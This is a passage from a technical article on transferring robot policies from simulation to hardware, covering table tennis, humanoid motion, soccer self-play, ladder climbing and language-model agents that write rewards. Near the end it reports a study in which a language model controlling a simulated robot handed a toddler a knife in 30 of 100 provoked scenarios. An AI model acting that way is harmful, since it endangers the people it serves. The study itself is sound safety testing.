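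| 26 February | Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75% | No |
| 4 March | Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |
| 18 March | Shiomi | 32 (women) | 100% | No |
| 18 March | Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| 25 March | Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33.3% | Yes |
| 25 March | Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| 21 April | Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |

The rankings are the players' career bests. In April 2026, Nagao, Shiomi and Ryuzaki were no longer ranked, while Kihara was 26th in the world and Hirano 31st. Some games ended 11–10, whereas DeepMind's study required a two-point lead to win a game.

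Ace beat seven of the eight professionals at least once, so it had improved since April 2025. It was less successful against men. In the four sessions with outside umpires, it won every match against two women, Kihara and Hirano, but only a third of its matches against Ryuzaki and half against Igarashi, both men. Hirano thought Ace could rank among the top ten women but only around 50th among men, who might get past its defence with stronger serves or more power.

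These results mostly show how Ace does against people who have not had time to study it. Shiomi was the only player to return for a second session, and she won a quarter of her matches in February and none in March. In DeepMind's study, some people had found weaknesses in the robot by the second game, but Ace has fewer obvious ones.

### What changed between the versions

Sony AI changed most of the system between the matches of April 2025 and those of 2026:

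| Part | April 2025 | February to April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Earlier recordings of human play | Added shots from the April 2025 matches and from tests against professionals |
| Physics models | Earlier models of flight, table bounce and racket contact | All three updated with data from competitive play |
| Rally policy | Several networks | One network with nine skills, about 4.5 million weights |
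| Critic | About an eighth of the later size | About 51.5 million weights |
| Search for serves | Genetic algorithm, one way of tossing the ball | Bayesian optimization, many ways of tossing the ball |
| Motors and weight | Original motors | Stronger motors in two joints, base more than 4 kg lighter |
| Delay in detecting the ball | About 10 ms | About 8.5 ms |

The new training data contained faster shots, which gave Ace less time to react. The team therefore added a reward for predicting where the ball would go and moving there early. DeepMind's robot had returned to the same starting pose after every shot, which made fast balls harder to reach.

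Stronger opponents also exposed errors in the simulator's physics. The team did not discover that its model overestimated air resistance on very fast balls until people hit harder smashes. With the drag formula from the 2022 robot, a ball that leaves the racket at 20 m/s travels about 2.5 metres in 0.15 seconds. If the simulated drag were 10% too high, the real ball would be almost 4 centimetres ahead of the simulated one, about the width of the ball. According to Sony AI, a more accurate simulator produced a better robot, which drew faster and more heavily spinning shots from its opponents, and those shots gave the team data for further corrections. The team also updated the residual models in Ace's simulator along with the equations.

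Ace's single rally network can aim left, right or at the middle, with topspin, backspin or little spin. Ace switches among these nine combinations during a match to be less predictable. DeepMind had kept its robot's skills in separate networks of about 10,000 weights each, partly to avoid forgetting. Sony AI instead used larger networks, which earned more reward in simulation.

The earlier search evolved serving motions in simulation for speed and spin. The new method, Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model to the serves tried so far and uses it to choose promising ones that differ from the rest. After the team began varying the toss, a form of domain randomization, they had to discard far fewer serves for failing on the real robot.

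The hardware changes let Ace accelerate faster and put more spin on the ball. The shorter detection delay is a smaller gain, although a ball at 20 m/s travels 3 centimetres in the 1.5 milliseconds saved.

No experiment isolates how much each change contributed. Sony AI would have to remove one change at a time and play many matches against comparable opponents. Guilherme Maeda, who leads Ace's performance evaluation, points out that people also vary from day to day. The larger networks improved the reward in simulation, but that does not show how many extra points they won against people. The evidence for varying the toss is more direct, since more of the serves worked on the real robot, but Sony AI gives no figures. Even the total improvement is hard to measure precisely, because the professionals in 2026 were not the same people as in 2025.

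Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals, but with much less spin than they can produce. Its simulator is still inaccurate for some extreme shots. When Ace returns some very hard smashes, the ball lands on the table in simulation but flies too far in reality.

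## Humanoid robots that learn from failed transfers and from playing each other

Sony AI used shots from real matches to correct the flight of the ball in Ace's simulator. A humanoid also needs an accurate simulation of its own body, because one weak push from an ankle can make it fall. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.35 metres tall, to copy athletes' movements, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's jump with a half-turn in the air. The policies did well in simulation, but the real robot followed the movements less accurately. The team recorded the robot's errors, trained a network that made the simulated robot err in the same way, and then retrained the policies in the corrected simulator.

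### From a video to a movement

Software first reconstructs a person's movement in three dimensions from a video. A simulated human body then tries to perform it, which filters out physically impossible reconstructions. A program adapts the remaining movements to the G1's proportions, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to reproduce them in simulation. The policy receives recent sensor readings, its previous commands, and a number that rises from 0 at the start of the movement to 1 at the end. It outputs a target angle for each of 23 joints.

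Jumps were hard to learn because a policy that kept falling on landing learned to avoid the penalty by staying on the ground. Gao and colleagues therefore ended an attempt at first only when the robot was 1.5 metres away from the intended movement, and gradually tightened this limit to 0.3 metres. They also started attempts at random points in the movement, so that the policy could practise landing before it had learned to take off.

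This first stage included some ordinary domain randomization. The team varied the friction, the strength of the joint controllers and the delay before a command took effect, and pushed the robot every ten seconds.

### The delta action model

The team ran the policies on the real G1 and recorded its commands and movements, using motion capture and the robot's own sensors. When they replayed the same commands in the simulator, the simulated robot moved differently. They then trained a second network, the delta action model, to adjust each command so that the simulated movement matched the recording:

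s_{t+1} = f_sim(s_t, a_t + Δ(s_t, a_t))

Here s_t is the state of the robot, a_t is the command, f_sim is the simulator and Δ is the learned adjustment. Reinforcement learning trains this network too. The program puts the simulated robot into a recorded state, and the reward is higher the closer the robot's next state comes to the recorded next state. A penalty keeps the adjustments small.

Swift's residual model corrected the simulator's prediction directly, whereas ASAP's network adjusts the command. The physics engine then computes every movement from that command, so a correction can't push a foot through the floor. However, the network can imitate only errors that a different command could have produced. For example, it can make a simulated motor weaker but can only partly imitate a slippery floor.

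Suppose a real ankle turns only 80% as far as the policy commands, while the simulated ankle turns the full distance:

1. A command of 10 degrees turns the real ankle by 8. The delta action model learns to subtract 2 degrees, and the simulated ankle now also turns by 8.
2. The movement still requires 10 degrees. When the policy trains again with the delta action model in place, it learns to command 12.5 degrees. The model subtracts 2.5, and the simulated ankle turns by 10.
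3. The team removes the delta action model and runs the policy on the real robot. The policy commands 12.5 degrees, and the real ankle turns by 10.

If the team left the model in place on the real robot, it would cut the command to 10 degrees and the ankle would again turn by only 8 degrees.

In this example, algebra gives 12.5 degrees without retraining. Gao and colleagues tried this kind of shortcut, but retraining gave lower errors. The algebra accounts for only one time step, and it can produce commands unlike any in the recordings, for which the delta action model is unreliable.

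### How much the correction helped

Gao and colleagues first compared methods using only simulators, training policies in Isaac Gym and treating two other simulators, Isaac Sim and Genesis, as the real world. The table shows the average distance, in millimetres, between the parts of the robot's body and their intended positions.

| Method | Isaac Sim, hard movements | Genesis, easy movements | Genesis, hard movements |
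| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomization only | 148 | 140 | 175 |
| System identification | 165 | 127 | 186 |
| Residual model that corrects the state | 137 | 168 | 190 |
| ASAP | 129 | 125 | 129 |

ASAP's policies also completed every movement, while those trained with the residual model failed on a third of the hard movements in Isaac Sim.

The comparison with system identification is weaker than it looks because the team tried only three values for each parameter, for example 95%, 100% and 105% of the body's mass. A finer search, like the one Bjelonic and colleagues ran for ANYmal, might have done better. ASAP also wasn't the most accurate on every measure. For the hard movements in Isaac Sim, the policy trained with domain randomization alone had a smaller error in joint positions relative to the robot's body (51.6 millimetres against ASAP's 56.5).

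The delta action model helps most when errors have time to build up. When the team replayed commands from Isaac Sim in Isaac Gym for a quarter of a second, the error was about 20 millimetres with or without the model. After one second, it was 81 millimetres without the model and 38 with it. Gao and colleagues also tested whether random changes to the commands would work as well as learned ones. Training with random changes reduced the error in Genesis, but only to about 150 millimetres at best, compared with 126 for ASAP.

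On the real G1, they compared ASAP only with the original policy, using two movements with an obvious gap between simulation and reality:

| Movement | Error before retraining | Error after retraining | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kick | 61.2 mm | 50.2 mm | 18% |
| LeBron James's "Silencer" celebration | 159 mm | 112 mm | 30% |

The delta action model was not trained on the celebration, which includes balancing on one leg, so the improvement suggests that it learned something about the robot that also applies to movements outside its training data.

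The team had little real data because collecting it overheated the motors during fast movements and broke two G1s. In simulation, a delta action model for all 23 joints had needed more than 400 recorded clips. For the real robot, the team settled for a model of the four ankle joints, which needed only 100. The ankles were a sensible choice because they move through a mechanical linkage that is hard to simulate. But the full version of ASAP has worked only between simulators, and the hardware results support only the much smaller four-joint correction.

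### Training against copies of the same policy

ASAP's policies follow a fixed movement and have no opponent. In table tennis, Abeyruwan and colleagues had to model the opponent from recordings of real players. Self-play avoids the need for such a model by having a policy compete against copies of itself. Both sides play badly at first, but as the policy improves, so do its opponents, and the training gets harder without anyone adjusting it.

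The Go program AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0 after three days of self-play. In a physical game such as soccer, self-play provides an opponent, but the physics still comes from the simulator. A policy and the copy it plays against can therefore both learn a kick that works only in simulation.

The choice of opponents also matters. Suppose three soccer tactics beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A policy that plays only its latest copy can keep cycling through them, winning each time without getting any better. To beat a mixture of old copies, it has to handle all three tactics.

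In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained a soccer-playing agent against randomly chosen copies of itself saved earlier in training. The robots were miniature humanoids with 20 joints and played one against one on a pitch 5 metres long. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robots and the ball.

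Self-play did not work from scratch. Depending on the set-up, the policy learned either to roll along the ground or to stand upright without learning to score. The team therefore first trained two skills separately, getting up after a fall and scoring against an untrained opponent, then combined them in one network and started self-play. They also influenced the style of play somewhat by adding rewards and by encouraging the policy to get up in a way similar to an existing hand-written program.

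The finished policy ran on the real robots without further training. Haarnoja and colleagues compared its movements with the robot's hand-written controllers:

| | Hand-written, real robot | Learned, simulation | Learned, real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.51 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 3.19 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.73 s | 0.93 s |
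| Ball speed after a standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.12 m/s | 2.02 m/s |

The performance gap is small compared with the advantage over the hand-written programs, except for the kick, where all three are about equal. The robot turned quickly by pivoting on one corner of its foot, which would be hard to program by hand.

In another test, the robot had ten seconds to get up from the ground and score. It scored in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real pitch. The real robot got up and kicked the ball every time, and the difference in scoring could be due to chance.

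The robot also reacted to its opponent. In all ten trials where a stationary opponent had the ball, the robot first walked into the path between the ball and its own goal. When the opponent stood in its way, the robot walked around it and scored in nine of ten trials. Haarnoja and colleagues had not programmed either tactic. However, a stationary opponent is a weak test of how well the robot would defend against a skilled one.

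### Soccer after 140 simulated years

The robotics company Skild AI used self-play for the Unitree G1, which is larger than DeepMind's miniature robots, and started from a much more capable policy than DeepMind did. That policy, S1, is a foundation model, a large network already trained on human videos and on data from sensor gloves, simulation and remotely controlled robots. According to Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), S1 then played more than 140 simulated years of soccer against recent versions of itself.

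The objective Skild AI describes, simply to score, applies only to the self-play stage. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) explains that S1 first practised drills for kicking and for dribbling at different speeds and in different directions. Each drill had its own reward and a human movement to copy. Self-play then combined these skills and produced new ones, including dribbling past a defender, shielding the ball and tackling. Takahashi's *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer* (2026) adds that passing has appeared in early games with four simulated players.

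| | DeepMind's soccer robots | Skild AI's S1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | Robotis OP3, a miniature humanoid | Unitree G1 |
| Training before self-play | Getting up, and scoring against an untrained opponent | General pretraining, then dribbling and kicking drills based on human movements |
| Opponents | Copies from throughout training | Recent copies |
| Evidence from real robots | Measured speeds and scoring rates | Video of a match |

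Rudin and colleagues' simulated ANYmals collected about 34 days of experience in 20 minutes. At that rate, Skild AI's 140 years of simulated experience would take about three weeks on a single graphics processor, though two humanoids and a ball are slower to simulate than a walking ANYmal. The company has not published its actual training time or how it transferred the policy to the robot.

The video shows the G1 playing against a person, so a policy from this training can run on hardware. But Skild AI gives no scores or success rates. It argues that models trained on human data cannot exceed human ability and that self-play will let robots go far beyond it. The soccer results do not yet test this claim, and the company says soccer robots are still far below human level.

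### Walking and climbing without further training

A video of a robot succeeding shows that it can succeed, but not how often. A policy that works only 20% of the time still has an 89% chance of producing at least one good recording in ten attempts. Results from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Reality Gap* that researchers had tested transfer methods for humanoid walking on different machines, which made it difficult to tell which methods mattered most.

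The company Figure presented its walking controller in March 2025, mainly through videos. According to Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties practised on varied terrain, where they tripped, slipped and were shoved. Part of the reward was for imitating human walking, with the heel landing first and the arms swinging in time with the legs. Without that part, the policy might have found an efficient but odd-looking gait.

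Figure also reduced the motor error on the robot itself. A control loop measures the torque at each joint more than a thousand times a second and corrects it towards the torque the policy's command calls for. This made the real motors behave more like the simulated ones, whereas Hwangbo and colleagues had changed the simulation to match ANYmal's real motors.

One video shows ten robots walking with the same network and no individual adjustments. This is good evidence that the policy tolerates small differences between machines, but Figure does not report how far the robots walked or how often they fell.

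In 2026, Georgia Tech announced another humanoid controller, developed under PhD student Feiyang Wu. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Faster, Cheaper Way to Teach a Humanoid Robot to Walk*, it takes less computation to train than the leading methods. Wu was surprised by how well it worked on surfaces it had not been trained on, but the announcement gives no success rates.

Climbing a ladder leaves much less room for error than walking on a floor, because a foot that misses a rung has nothing else to land on. In *LadderMan*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught an unmodified Unitree G1 to climb up and down ladders using its depth camera, and counted how many climbs succeeded.

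They began with one recording of a person on one ladder. From this they trained expert policies in simulation, each for a different ladder slope and rung spacing. The reward required the legs to follow the recording closely but gave the arms more freedom, so the hands could reach rungs in other places. It also rewarded the robot for putting its hands and feet at suitable points on each rung. The experts were given the ladder's exact position. A final policy learned to imitate them from depth images, much as ANYmal's student learned from its teacher, but it was also trained on a reward of its own. The weight on imitation fell during training so the policy could learn to recover from mistakes that the experts never made.

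Depth cameras often measure thin rungs badly. Zhao and colleagues mostly dealt with this by improving the real images, using a pretrained network that computes cleaner depth from the camera's stereo view. OpenAI would probably have added many kinds of random error to the simulated images instead. In 10% of training cases, Zhao and colleagues also hid everything except the rungs, because real ladders have rails and supports that the simulated ones lacked.

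They tested the complete system and three reduced versions on three real ladders, with ten attempts each:

| Version | Ladder A | Ladder B | Ladder C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete system | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary depth images | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| No hiding of rails and supports | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ladder A was the one in the original recording. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but the differences between the versions are too large to be due to luck.

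The complete system still performs worse on the real robot than in simulation. In simulation, it succeeded more than 95% of the time on ladders with slopes between 55 and 65 degrees and rungs 24 to 28 centimetres apart. Ladder C falls within this range, but the real robot failed on it in three of ten attempts. If the true success rate were 95%, three or more failures in ten attempts would occur only about once in 90 such tests.

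When the G1 succeeded, it was nearly as fast as a person, taking about 3.4 seconds per rung compared with 3.2 for the two people Zhao and colleagues timed. The researchers have not yet extended the policy to vertical ladders.

The videos also show the robot replacing a light bulb and straightening a painting at the top of the ladder. For these tasks, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the arms while a separate policy kept the robot balanced, and the ladder was already in position. *Fiatlux* (2026) proposes a harder simulated test in which the robot has to place the ladder, climb it, change the bulb and dispose of the old one, all without human control.

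A change of hardware can make climbing easier. Vogel, Baines and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Ladder Climbing with a Quadrupedal Robot*, fitted a four-legged robot with hooked feet. The robot succeeded in 90% of real attempts on ladders angled between 70 and 90 degrees, with no training on the physical machine. The comparison with the G1 is not entirely fair, since Vogel's policy was given the ladder's geometry and used motion capture instead of seeing the rungs.

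### Whether a deployed robot should keep learning

All these humanoids ran with frozen policies, meaning the network's weights no longer changed. In the position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue against this practice, which they call "train-then-fix".

Behdin and colleagues start from the claim that the real world is too complex for any finite network to handle optimally in every situation. The world also changes after deployment. Joints wear, new situations arise, owners want different things, and the agent's own actions alter its surroundings. If the agent still receives a reward that shows how well it is doing, they argue, it wastes useful information by not learning from it.

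They illustrate the point with a simulated pendulum. A motor has to swing a rod upright and hold it there while rust gradually increases the friction in the hinge. One agent keeps learning for 250,000 time steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copy its policy and run the copy without further learning. These frozen copies eventually do as well as the learning agent if the hinge stays clean, but if it rusts, each copy gets worse until the researchers make the next one. The copies never learned to use the larger torques that the added friction requires.

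OpenAI's block-turning policy did much worse after the team updated the robot hand, which gives some support from real hardware. But Hwangbo and colleagues' walking policies kept working for months as the ANYmal robot wore down. A policy with memory, like OpenAI's, can also adjust to some changes without changing its weights. Behdin and colleagues reply that such a policy can adapt only within the range of conditions covered in training.

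The main argument for freezing a policy is that test results apply only to the policy tested. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, engineers need about 300 consecutive trials without a failure. If the policy's weights change overnight, the robot may have learned to compensate for a worn knee, but it may also have forgotten how to recover from a slip. D'Ambrosio and colleagues kept their robot's table tennis skills in separate networks partly for this reason.

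Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a policy is not safe either, because its performance may deteriorate until someone notices. They recommend monitoring a learning system continuously and keeping an older policy ready to take over. This would catch a gradual decline, but a humanoid on a ladder may fall before the older policy takes over.

Robots also often lack a reliable reward once they leave the laboratory. The delta action model needed motion capture to measure the G1's errors, which few homes or factories have. A robot could even learn the wrong thing from a worn sensor's readings. Behdin and colleagues apply their argument only where a trustworthy reward exists. Their two commercial examples, code completion and matching drivers with passengers at Lyft, get such rewards from hundreds of millions of decisions. One bad decision does little harm in those settings, whereas Gao and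 colleagues broke two robots while collecting about a hundred clips.

An intermediate option is to keep collecting data from deployed robots, retrain in a corrected simulator, and test the new policy before installing it. Behdin and colleagues agree that regular retraining is a form of continued learning, but object that people decide when it happens and that performance drops until they do it. That delay may be acceptable for walking robots, because wear usually takes weeks or months to matter and retraining a walking policy can take less than an hour. A fleet like Figure's also benefits from sharing one policy, since ten robots that each learned on their own would soon need ten separate sets of tests.

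## Language models that write the rewards and simulator settings

People still do most of the work between training runs. Rudin and colleagues had to choose and weight nine reward terms for ANYmal. Bahnam and colleagues added a penalty to their reward after a racing drone's motors overheated. Engineers also choose the randomization ranges, watch the robot fail, decide what to change and train again. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were not as good as they could be.

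Most of these changes are edits to code, so a language model can make them. Eureka uses GPT-4 to write the reward. In later systems, language models also choose the randomization ranges, read the logs of real trials and correct the simulator.

### How Eureka revises a reward

Eureka searches for a reward in rounds:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available measurements, such as joint angles and object positions.
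2. It writes 16 different reward functions. Some contain bugs, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each working function.
4. The program scores each policy with a fixed measure of success that people have supplied, such as how often a drawer opened.
5. GPT-4 receives the function with the best score, along with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

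Each run has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, training up to 400 policies for each task. GPT-4 cannot change the measure in step 4, so writing a more generous reward does not by itself improve a policy's score.

Suppose the task is to open a drawer, and GPT-4's first reward is

reward = exp(−10d) + 2x

Here d is the distance between the gripper and the handle, and x is how far the drawer is open, both in metres. With invented numbers, the training record might look like this:

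| | Start of training | Middle | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance term, exp(−10d) | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Opening term, 2x | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Success rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The success rate shows only that the policy failed. The distance term shows that the gripper learned to stop about 2 centimetres from the handle, and the opening term shows that it never pulled. A revised reward might be

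reward = 0.3 exp(−10d) + g + 10x

where g is 1 if the gripper has closed on the handle and 0 otherwise. Waiting beside the handle now earns at most 0.3 per time step, while holding the drawer open by 30 centimetres earns up to 4.3.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged robots, a drone and pairs of robot hands. Its rewards matched or beat human-written ones on 24 tasks (83%), with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The comparison was fairly demanding because the researchers who designed the tasks had written the human rewards, and the learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit those rewards.

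When the feedback to GPT-4 contained only the success scores, without the record of each reward term, the average normalized score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. GPT-4 also did worse when it wrote 32 reward functions at once than when it wrote 16 and then revised the best.

A fixed measure of success can leave out things people care about. In another experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what to improve, and GPT-4 used the description to revise the reward. The resulting humanoid ran a little more slowly than the one trained with the best automatic reward, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its gait.

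All these results are from simulation, as is Eureka's best-known demonstration, in which a Shadow Hand spins a pen between its fingers. OpenAI used the same type of hand for the Rubik's Cube.

### DrEureka on a real robot

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) took a policy trained with a plain Eureka reward and ran it on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The robot did not move forward. A simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search based only on the simulated score tends to drop the reward terms that would prevent this.

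DrEureka's first change is to prompt GPT-4 to include safety terms, such as stability and smooth movement, when it writes the reward. The search then tests these terms together with the rest of the reward. If an engineer instead added a penalty afterwards and gave it too much weight, the robot might hardly move.

The next step tests the physical conditions under which the first policy works. The program varies one simulator parameter at a time, keeps the others at their normal values, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. For the Go1, the friction coefficient could be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the motors could be half or twice as strong as normal. These ranges can still be too wide for training, because a policy that works with weak motors or on a slippery floor may fail when the two are combined.

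GPT-4 therefore receives the ranges as limits and chooses which parameters to vary and by how much. For example, it chose low values for how strongly the robot bounces off surfaces because the task did not involve bouncing. It wrote 16 sets of ranges, and one policy was trained with each. Unlike the ranges in OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, these stayed fixed during training.

The team ran the policies on a real track 5 metres long, with a target speed of 2 metres per second:

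| Reward | Randomization ranges | Speed on the real robot | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Plain Eureka | None | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 m/s | 4.83 m |
| DrEureka | Full range the first policy survived | 1.43 m/s | 4.33 m |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice without the tests | 0.09 m/s | 0.31 m |
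| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice, average of 16 sets | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice, best of 16 sets | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |

The average is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best result, because the team found the best policy only by running all 16 on the robot. The average speed was 1.66 metres per second, still about a quarter faster than the human design, although speeds varied considerably between trials.

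Without the tests, 15 of GPT-4's 16 policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous, and many immediately triggered the robot's protective power cut-off. GPT-4's own choice of ranges also helped, since ranges drawn at random from within the tested limits gave an average speed of only 0.98 metres per second.

DrEureka's results with a robot hand were more mixed. The hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible without seeing it. On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube 4.67 radians and held it for 16 seconds. The human-designed policy turned it only 3.24 radians but held it for the full 20 seconds. The best of the 16 DrEureka policies turned the cube 9.39 radians without dropping it.

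Ma and colleagues then tried having the robot walk on top of a yoga ball, a task for which nobody had designed any settings. The simulator could not model the soft, bouncy ball accurately. In the laboratory, the Go1 stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds, with a loose strap connecting it to a person in case it fell. The simulated robot averaged 10.7 seconds, probably because the simulator kept changing the physics and pushing it. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot once kept going for more than four minutes, and it stayed on when people kicked the ball or let air out of it.

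DrEureka does not use these real trials to improve the simulator. It also has no good way to choose among the 16 policies beforehand, because each trained in a different set of simulated worlds, so their scores are hard to compare.

### Agents that learn from real trials

By 2026, language models could run as coding agents, which edit files, start programs and use the results to decide what to do next. *HARBOR* (2026) describes agents that set up a simulated task, write the reward, choose the randomization ranges and train the policy. Other agents also use results from physical machines. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents experiment directly on real robot arms. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) and *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), agents correct a simulator as well.

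| | ENPIRE | SimEX | RoboBuilder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent produces | Control code or a trained policy | Control code | A robot design and its motor program |
| Example task | Inserting pins into holes | Folding a towel | Crossing an obstacle |
| Real testing | About 5 hours on one robot for the block-pushing task | 5 trials per task, about 10 minutes | Up to 3 tries for each design, 135 robots in all |
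| Human work during the loop | None after the initial set-up | Resetting the scene after each trial | Building and testing every robot |
| Success on real hardware | 99%, with eight retries | 26 of 30 trials | 73% of designs at the two easier levels, 93% after redesign |

ENPIRE's agents first write programs that return the objects to their starting positions and judge whether an attempt succeeded, and people give feedback on these programs until they work. The agents can then experiment without supervision. They read logs, look up published methods, change the training code and run the robot again. The success rate is higher than it would be for single tries because the robot may try again after a failure. If tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44% of them would have a 99% chance of succeeding within eight. The team allowed retries to measure how well the robot recovers from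 its mistakes.

SimEX needs far fewer real trials. From a photograph and a description of the workspace, an agent builds a rough simulation, invents practice tasks and writes a library of functions for seeing and moving objects. After each real trial, the agent runs several simulated ones. It replays the robot's program in the simulator and, if the failure does not appear there, edits the simulator until the failure appears. It writes several possible repairs, each based on a different explanation of the failure, tests them in simulation and chooses one for the next real trial.

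Hu and colleagues tested this method against four others, the best of which succeeded in 3 of 30 real trials. One was their own version of ENPIRE, which had only five practice trials per task, although Xiao and colleagues designed the original to practise for hours. A comparison between two versions of SimEX is more informative. In barcode-scanning tests that used a second simulator in place of the real robot, SimEX succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 58% when the agent had to repair its code without first testing the repairs in simulation. Testing repairs in simulation therefore helped the agent make better use of each trial.

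RoboBuilder's agents design small robots from toy-like bricks, motors and 3D-printed parts. At first, the simulator used published data about the parts. Fifteen designs crossed their obstacles in simulation, but none did so in 44 real tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of place. An agent then asked for measurements, which showed, for example, that a friction pin held against a torque of only 4.5 newton-millimetres, not 24.5. It also compared videos of the real runs with the simulation and added missing effects to the simulator, such as slipping gears and a battery whose voltage drops under load.

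These robots are unusually sensitive to simulator errors because they have no feedback. Each motor follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so a robot that slips cannot correct itself as ANYmal can. Even with the corrected simulator, when Nehme and colleagues included the hardest level, only 66% of the designs that passed in simulation crossed the real course.

At the two easier levels, the agent could watch the video after a failure, adjust the simulator and redesign the robot. The program accepted a change to the simulator only if the failed design then failed in simulation too. This rule prevents some bad corrections, but a wrong change can sometimes reproduce the right motion, as with Chebotar's drawer.

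An agent also needs real data it can learn from. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a simulator for the humanoid Digit with an automatic fitting method. Digit fell whenever it tried to walk backwards, so the recordings contained no proper backward steps, and the method could not find settings that reproduced the fall. Measuring individual parts, as RoboBuilder's agent did, might help in such cases because the robot does not have to walk first.

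### A simulated humanoid with a language model in control

A language model can also control a robot directly. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test in which models control a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

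GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no attempt at the laundry task ended with any items in the washing machine.

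A test like this can compare models under the same conditions and find tasks that none of them can do yet, without breaking any robots. But it cannot show that Astra would succeed 61% of the time with a real G1. Xiao and colleagues gave three coding agents the task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, both in simulation and on a real robot. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

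Such failures occur partly because coding agents usually treat the simulator as a complete description of the task, according to *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026). Their code may rely on exact measurements or contact behaviour that a real robot does not have. Failures in simulation are also inconclusive. Cloth is hard to simulate, so the models' trouble with laundry could be partly due to the simulated cloth.

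In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), GPT Astra guided a real G1 humanoid through an unfamiliar kitchen, where the robot collected bags of coffee and threw away old cartons. Astra decided where to go and what to pick up, and ready-made skills for walking, grasping and opening drawers produced the movements, so the demonstration tests planning more than motor control.

Simulation also allows tests that would be too dangerous with a real robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models in control of a simulated robot in everyday situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, although the models almost always behaved safely when they only answered questions about the same situations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the 30% does not estimate how often this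 would happen in a home.

### How much faster the whole cycle becomes

Automation speeds up the work done on computers. DrEureka took about three hours to produce its policies, while two conventional methods that tested policies on the robot between rounds took 10 and 20 hours. The effect on the whole cycle depends on how long the hardware trials take.

Suppose redesigning the reward and simulator takes an engineer three hours, training takes 20 minutes, and testing the robot takes two hours. One round then lasts 5 hours and 20 minutes. If an agent does the redesign in 10 minutes, the round lasts 2 hours and 30 minutes. The redesign is 18 times as fast, but the whole round is only about twice as fast. Even if redesign and training took no time, the round would be only 2.7 times as fast as before.

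RoboBuilder is an extreme case because every new design needs a new robot. The agents ran 16,427 simulations, while people spent an estimated 240 hours building, repairing and testing 135 robots, or almost two hours per robot.

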